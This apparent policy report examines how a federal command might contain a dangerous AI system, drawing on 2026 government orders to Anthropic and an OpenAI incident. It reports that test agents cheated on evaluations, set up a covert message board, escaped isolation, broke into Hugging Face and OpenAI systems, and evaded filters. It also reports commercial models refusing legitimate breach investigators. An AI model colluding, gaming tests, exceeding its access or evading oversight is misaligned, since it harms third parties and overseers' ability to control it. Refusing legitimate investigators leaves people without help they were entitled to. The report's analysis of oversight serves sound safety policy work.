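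The bill has two weaknesses as a basis for an emergency command. It applies only to large developers, which according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* are companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. It would not cover a thief, or a small company running a copy of a published model. The bill also seems to say little about data centers that the developers don't own.

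Second, the fine for ignoring a shutdown order is at most $20 million a day, almost 15 times the daily revenue of a developer that only just qualifies. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue would earn more each day than it paid in fines, so it could afford to keep a model running while it argued in court. The government has separate powers to make a developer withdraw a model, and it has already tested some of them on Anthropic.

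### Why 99% might not be enough

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous AI system has spread through data centers with 200,000 chips. Each copy needs eight chips to run, so there could be up to 25,000 copies. If a command orders all the data centers off but shuts down only 99% of the chips, the 2,000 still running are enough for 250 copies.

| Share of chips turned off | Chips still running | Copies they could run |
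|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,000 | 250 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 25 |
| 99.99% | 20 | 2 |
| 99.999% | 2 | 0 |

To be certain that no copy could run, the command would have to turn off all but seven of the 200,000 chips. A vaccine program that delivered 99% of its order would be a great success, but turning off 99% of the chips would leave 2,000 running.

The example makes partial success look worse than it might be. The 2,000 chips may be scattered in small groups that can't work together, and many may not hold a copy of the model. Even 250 copies could do only 1% of the work that 25,000 could. If the danger comes from how much work the system can do, such as how many computers it can attack at once, a 99% shutdown removes most of the danger and gives investigators far fewer places to search.

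But if a single copy could restart the problem once the data centers reopened, the command would still have to find the remaining copies. The shutdown would be valuable because it would give the command time to find them.

The percentage is also accurate only if the command knows the total. If there were 210,000 chips and the command did not know about 10,000 of them, it would still report 99%, but 12,000 chips would be running, enough for 1,500 copies. Official estimates of the 2010 oil leak were wrong by a much larger factor. The command should therefore report how many chips it has not yet confirmed as off and estimate how many it may not know about.

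### Choosing a goal

The plans and the example suggest four possible goals. Vaccine doses were easy to count, independently verifiable, hard to undo, and valuable even if only some were delivered. Each of the four goals falls short of vaccine doses on at least one of these criteria.

| Goal | Can officials count it? | Can an outsider check it? | Does progress last? | Is partial success worth much? |
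|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies stopped | Only the copies they know about | Yes, with access to operators' records | Not if a remaining copy can spread | Possibly very little |
| Chips powered down | Yes, if they have a full list of chips | Yes, by visiting sites and reading power meters | Only until operators turn the chips back on | It limits what the system can do but may not stop it |
| Stolen weights recovered | No, because the thief can keep a copy | Almost never | No | Very little, since one copy is enough |
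| Services restored | Yes | Yes, the users will know | Yes, if the threat is gone | Yes, every hospital or bank helps |

Restoring services looks best in the table but would be dangerous as the only goal. A command could meet it perfectly by never shutting anything down, and one that ordered a shutdown would face pressure to end it before anyone had finished checking. Restoring services would make more sense as a limit on the response, such as a maximum number of hours that emergency rooms could be without their records.

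During a shutdown, the command could most easily count the chips it has powered down. Like a count of vaccine doses in a freezer, this would show what the command has done but not whether people are safer. The number of copies of the AI it has stopped would be a better measure of safety, although the command might never know how many copies there were. Recovering stolen model weights isn't a realistic goal.

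Supporters of a joint command could reply that it doesn't need one fixed number. BP and the government changed goals several times in 2010 before they capped the well. Operation Warp Speed loosened its target and still produced far more doses than the country needed. On this view, the government could choose a measure for each kind of emergency in advance, much as BP and federal officials agreed on pressure limits before they closed the well. For example:

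- **For a system still inside one developer's network:** the hours until every known copy is paused and an outside examiner has confirmed it.
- **For a system in several companies' data centers:** the number of chips not yet confirmed as off, with a limit on how long essential services can be down.
- **For stolen weights:** the share of likely targets that have protected themselves against what the model can do.
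- **For a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks:** the share of essential organizations that have installed the most urgent patches and are still running.

This is a good answer for the first and last of these, because someone can check the result fairly quickly. It's weaker for a system that has spread, since the goal in 2010 could change safely only because everyone could see on camera whether oil was still coming out. For stolen weights, the measure is about defense, and meeting it would still leave the thief with the model.

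Choosing measures in advance also works only if officials know which kind of emergency they have. In the first hours they may not be able to tell whether a system has left its developer's network, or whether it is malfunctioning or resisting them. It would be safer to assume that it has spread, start looking for copies elsewhere immediately, and switch to the easier measure only when someone outside the developer has confirmed that no copies exist.

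## The federal orders to Anthropic, 2026

A containment plan is only useful if the developer stops a model when officials tell it to. In 2026 the federal government twice tested something close to this with Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department demanded that the company drop its last limits on military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. In June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone within hours. These cases are the best available evidence of how a frontier developer reacts to federal orders, though neither was an AI emergency.

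### The dispute over military use

Claude was well established in the Defense Department before the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

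Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for defense users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

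In the fall of 2025, the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and existing law didn't account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought a supplier shouldn't set such limits. Thayer (2026) defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

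Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, also complained that the company would allow exceptions to its limits only if officials called to ask in real time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. If Michael's account is right, the department had a fair point, since a command can't wait for a company to approve each step in a crisis. Any exceptions would have to be written into the contract beforehand.

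On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called this position "incoherent" because the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that its technology was essential.

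Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". The Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation on March 5, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* reported.

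Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have obeyed an order under it. The law firm Willkie (2026) described the designation as apparently a step back from using the act.

Trump's directive also disrupted the agencies that an AI emergency command would need. The Treasury Department stopped using Anthropic's products, and the Department of Homeland Security blocked its staff from using them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the filter for nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the directive.

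### Two courts, two answers

The Defense Department designated Anthropic under two laws, one for military purchasing and one for federal purchasing generally. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, though she wrote that the department was free to buy its own AI elsewhere.

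The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude that blocked authorized work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

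As a result, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which could change this. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

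Courts may be even less willing to intervene during an emergency. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict".

The September ruling could also make a developer look like a greater supply chain risk for building a remote shutdown switch, which an emergency command would want it to have. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

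Anthropic told the California court that it can't access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Defense Department is running it, and the government offered no evidence against this. If a version of Claude turned out to be dangerous, an order to Anthropic would therefore not stop the military's copies, and the department would have to turn them off itself.

### Export controls on an AI model

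Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order by letter from the Commerce Department to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

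Commerce used export controls, which work roughly like this:

1. **Commerce decides that a technology needs a license.** It can write a general rule or send a letter to one company. In 2022, for example, it wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia to say that it needed a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China.
2. **The rule covers foreigners in the United States as well as shipments abroad.** Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The usual rules make an exception for permanent residents.
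3. **The company gets a license or stops.** Commerce can refuse the license or attach conditions to it.
4. **A company that goes ahead anyway can face severe penalties.** Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million each.

Anthropic suspended access for everyone, although the order concerned only foreigners, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have kept serving Americans only by asking each of them for proof of citizenship, and the order took effect immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks. It is unclear whether Commerce expected the order to cut off Americans too.

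The legal basis was open to argument. Users of Fable 5 send it questions and get answers, but they never receive the model weights. Commerce had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. A company could argue that access to a model is a similar service, and the government could reply that the answers may contain controlled technology. Anthropic doesn't appear to have challenged the order in court. It would have had fewer arguments than it had against the Pentagon, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Judge Lin relied on.

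Export controls can quickly take a model away from its users, but they would be much less useful for containing it. The June order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to turn them off. American employees could apparently have kept running both. An order like this would not shut down a model that had escaped its operators' control.

### The disputed evidence

Commerce's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released the same evening, said the government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, officials had so far described the evidence only verbally, and it seemed to consist of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which is routine work for defenders.

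The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon team had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

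Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But it also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Commerce doesn't seem to have published its own evidence. It's also unclear whether anyone there consulted CAISI, the part of the department best able to judge the report, before sending the letter.

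Supporters of the order could say that officials had to act before they were sure. Mythos 5 was better at hacking than almost any human expert, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards that someone claimed to have bypassed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the government was worried about China getting access. OpenAI's rule for alarms about its own systems also calls for acting before staff are sure, by pausing unless they can quickly rule out a problem.

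This is a reasonable defense of the first day or two, but a much weaker one of an 18-day shutdown, because someone could have quickly tried the same prompts on other models. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since no company knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. An emergency command would need a deadline for an independent tester to review an order like this one.

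### How access returned

The government restored access in two stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were American organizations. On June 30, he wrote that the company no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

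Foreign cyber defenders waited longest for Mythos 5. Any Project Glasswing partners abroad that had the model lost it on June 12. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners and some American ones. It didn't name them. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so defenders could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview. Even so, the sudden loss reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. An emergency command might need those countries' help to find copies of an escaped AI system in their data centers.

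Anthropic made changes before it got its models back. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments:

- The government would get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and would join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
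- It would provide staff and compute for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these changes as partly a continuation of existing work. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Neither side seems to have published a formal agreement, so outsiders can't tell which changes the government insisted on. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as Paubox reported. The next developer to receive such a letter still wouldn't know what it had to do to satisfy the government.

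The government had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with Anthropic in the weeks before the launch. Early access didn't prevent a confrontation three days after release, though it may help officials understand a model.

### Why Anthropic refused in February and obeyed in June

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had a legal right to refuse the contract the Pentagon proposed in February. The June letter, by contrast, was a legal order that carried criminal penalties.

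The penalties can't be the whole explanation, because refusing the Pentagon was expensive too. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although the Congressional Research Service found some signs that the financial effect might be small. The company accepted that risk to keep two limits it considered essential. In June it gave up its newest models over evidence it thought was wrong. By then it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, although it wanted this done under a law with a clear and fair process.

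It also matters that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow something, while Commerce wanted it to stop something. A company that stops selling a model for two weeks loses money, but it doesn't have to help with anything it thinks is wrong. This is encouraging for containment, because the most important order would be to stop.

An emergency command might also need a developer's active help, such as the use of its best model to defend hospitals or attack a foreign thief's computers. Anthropic's terms for defense users already allowed offensive cyber operations, so neither of its two limits would clearly have prevented these uses. But searching private computers across the country for copies of an escaped system could look a lot like mass surveillance of Americans. It would be better to settle such cases before an emergency.

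We should be careful about generalizing from June. Anthropic favors regulation more than most of its competitors do. The two models had been out for three days, so few customers depended on them, and the company could keep selling all its other models. A developer might resist much harder if the government ordered it to withdraw its main product while its rivals kept theirs.

### What the Defense Production Act could require

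No court has decided how far the government can direct an AI developer under the Defense Production Act, a question Hegseth's threat raised. The Act's definition of "national defense" now includes emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure, so an AI emergency would probably qualify.

| Possible demand | Argument that the Act allows it | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Serve government orders first | This is the Act's main purpose, and it covers services as well as goods | A supplier can normally reject an order for something it doesn't sell |
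| Hand over test results and security records | The president can collect information from industry for national defense | The power is meant for studying what industry can produce, not for supervising a product |
| Set aside compute for the response | The president can allocate facilities and services | The government has to show that national defense requires it |
| Provide a model without usage limits | The president can set conditions when he allocates a service | The limits are part of the developer's normal terms of sale |
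| Retrain a model or remove its safeguards | The result is a custom version of an existing product | The developer doesn't sell such a model, and forcing it to make one may violate the First Amendment |
| Switch a model off | Rules under the Act let officials order a company to stop using particular facilities | The Act exists to obtain supplies, not to ban dangerous products |

The first demand is the safest legally, and Operation Warp Speed relied on the same power. The second relies on the power behind the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order. Critics argued that the rule stretched the Act too far, and Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

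Hegseth's demand falls near the middle of the table. The two limits on Claude were contract terms, so removing them might not have required changing the model. Anthropic could have argued that the rules under the Act normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms. The government could have answered that the same rules let Commerce override such a rejection. An order to retrain the model would be harder to justify, since the government would be asking for a product that didn't exist and that the company thought was unsafe.

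The last demand matters most for containment. Its best precedent is from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to stop companies from exporting masks and other protective equipment without its approval. The government had therefore used the Act to block sales as well as to speed them up. But the purpose was to keep scarce masks for Americans, and that reason would not apply to shutting down a dangerous model. The government might do better to argue that it needed the developer's computers and engineers for the emergency response, which would take them away from the model.

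Even if the government won the argument, deliberately disobeying an order under the Act carries only a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine is trivial for a frontier developer. The government could ask a court for an injunction, but that would take time. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically, so a command couldn't assume its powers would always be available.

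Two less well-known parts of the Act might be more useful. One protects companies from being sued for complying with an order, so a developer that shut down a hospital's AI tools on government instructions would have a defense. The other gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. The government used this in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. A similar agreement could let rival AI developers share data and engineers during an emergency, which oil companies were reluctant to do in 2010.

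### Paying for a product or ordering its withdrawal

Money gave the government influence over the vaccine makers, but it gives much less over a frontier developer. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so the whole agreement equaled less than half a percent of a year's revenue. Losing other customers was a far bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the government's business.

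Paying a developer to withdraw a model might still be affordable. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $2.3 billion from all its products in 18 days, only a little more than the value of the government's first order from Pfizer. A command could offer to cover the lost revenue, which would make it easier for a worried executive to report a problem early.

But money can't easily restore a developer's market position, since customers may move to a better model during a month-long pause. Full compensation would also encourage companies to release risky models, because they would collect their usual revenue even if the government withdrew the models. The government could reduce that incentive by paying less than the full amount, or by paying only developers that had met agreed safety standards.

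A withdrawal is also much faster than a purchase, since Anthropic removed two models in one evening. An order therefore works better in the first hours of an emergency, and the government can settle payment afterwards.

### What other developers have said

Other developers' statements give only a rough idea of how they would respond. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license advanced models and require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

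Companies have been less enthusiastic about specific laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, partly because they wanted such rules to come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it, and Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

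Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns about military use. By May 2026, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. These agreements show that some developers will accept terms that Anthropic wouldn't, but not whether they would stop selling a model when ordered to.

OpenAI has come closest to a similar test. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A request is a weaker test than an order, because a company can negotiate over it without breaking the law. The accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. No developer seems to have publicly promised to shut down its main model on a federal order it considered mistaken.

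## The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI shut the models down without an order from anyone. No joint command existed, and the two companies did nearly all of the containment themselves. The breach is therefore some of the best evidence of what happens when developers handle a loss of control alone.

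### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

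The agents were not meant to talk to each other, but they set up a message board inside OpenAI's network and used it to share discoveries, passwords and requests for help. Some got onto the internet and looked for answers on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials for its databases and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public.

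Early accounts suggested only one or two agents were involved. On August 26, METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, published a review it had carried out with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to join, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

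The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers from cheating, but they believed the test also checked how they had found those answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting unauthorized internet access |
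| June 27 | An alarm leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over a service that supplies software to the test environment, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
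| July 19 | A new alarm goes off at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models, locks up the weights and stops related training |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had missed |

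Axios pointed out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In July, the managers in charge of the response did not understand what the message board meant, although other staff had seen it in May. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying what these agents had done.

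The alarm on July 19 was about a separate break-in, this time into OpenAI's own systems. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, according to OpenAI's technical report. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

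OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while dealing with its own breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

By then Hugging Face had removed the intruders, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected servers. Its own AI tools had helped detect the attack. But when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attackers' commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A command could avoid this problem by arranging in advance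 for trusted responders to use the best models without those restrictions.

### What the government knew and did

Very little is public about the government's response. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had told "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them. The FBI was apparently one of them, since Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its models' role only after the FBI had heard about the breach. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. The FBI may well have investigated, but nothing public shows what it did or whether it contacted OpenAI.

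OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. An unnamed person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the company had been in contact with the U.S. government since learning of the breach. Neither gave dates or named an agency. OpenAI's technical report mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood in its account of the initial response, but no government body.

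The White House knew about the breach by July 23, when an official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. OpenAI had told the public about the breach two days earlier.

CISA's only visible step came on August 27, when it reportedly added two software flaws that the agents had exploited to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The agents had started using one of them seven weeks earlier. A flaw can go on the list regardless of who exploited it, so Forkast, an online news site, overstated the listing's significance when it called it the first official federal acknowledgment that AI agents were a major cause of such attacks.

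CISA was in a poor position to do more. It never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to contact there, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CAISI appears to have said nothing publicly about the breach.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI also slowed work on models that had nothing to do with the breach. On August 7, it paused any internal use of Astra, its next major model, that did not meet new security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation*. Later that month, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

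On September 20, just over three weeks after that run restarted, another agent evaded an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

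These pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept expensive delays without a government order. But OpenAI decided what to pause, for how long and when it was safe to resume. The September escape suggests that the August safeguards were incomplete, though OpenAI caught it within days, whereas the message board had lasted for weeks.

### The victims who found out late

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but other victims had to wait for a developer to tell them. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. By September 25, it had notified dozens of organizations, including some governments, about its models' behavior. News reports named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties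 About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* that former officials had warned in August that agents might intrude on government systems by accident.

The delay was particularly long in Australia. An AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, on June 18, and the Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days later. In that time, a criminal could have found and used the same weakness. An American command would have no authority over an Australian health system, but it could pass on a warning through the two countries' cyber agencies, which already have close contacts.

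Anthropic's agents caused a smaller problem for the State Department by submitting incomplete visa applications. An incomplete form is only a nuisance, but the official who receives it can't easily tell whether a confused traveler or a malfunctioning AI submitted it. Only the developer has the records to explain what happened, so even a trivial incident can waste a lot of time if the developer doesn't report it.

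Anthropic also disclosed in late July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during hacking tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

### Which laws required a report

No federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government about the breach. The laws that came closest would each have sent the report to a different office.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Did it apply to the breach? |
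|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, less clearly for the unreleased model |
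| The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | CISA | 72 hours | Probably not, since it puts the duty on certain victims |

California's law was the most relevant American one, but its definitions are narrow, and the breach caused no harm of the kind they describe. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

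The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents were cheating on a test and posed no such risk. California could answer that the agents had built a hidden way to communicate and used it to attack another company. If the law applied, OpenAI had until about August 4 to report the incident. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

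California's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers is separate, and those reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police.

The federal cyber reporting law, passed in 2022, depends on rules that CISA has repeatedly delayed. The law also puts the duty to report on the organization under attack. That makes sense for ordinary hacking, where the attacker won't report itself, but it does little for a victim that hasn't noticed the attack. When the attacker is an AI agent, its developer may be the first to know and can reasonably be asked to report it. Proposals for a federal law requiring developers to do so were still under discussion in late 2026.

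According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found in September that the attacks had exposed gaps in state AI laws and that regulators were relying on consumer protection law and lawsuits instead.

Fear of prosecution could also discourage developers from reporting incidents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally break into computers. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under it when the intruder was an autonomous agent. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wondered why nobody had faced charges. While the question of liability is open, a developer has a good reason to call its lawyers before the FBI. A reporting law could offer some protection to companies that report quickly.

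### When a joint command could have helped

**Finding the source.** A command would probably have been most useful between July 16 and July 20. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but had not realized they were the attackers. The evidence connecting the two was simply the name of an OpenAI server, which appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Only a few companies could have been running agents this capable, so a command could have sent each of them the technical details and asked them to check their records within hours.

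If that had worked on July 16, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they broke into its own servers on July 19. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a worried customer, and neither company noticed the connection, so a command would have needed staff who knew which details to compare. It is also unclear how soon Hugging Face found the server's name.

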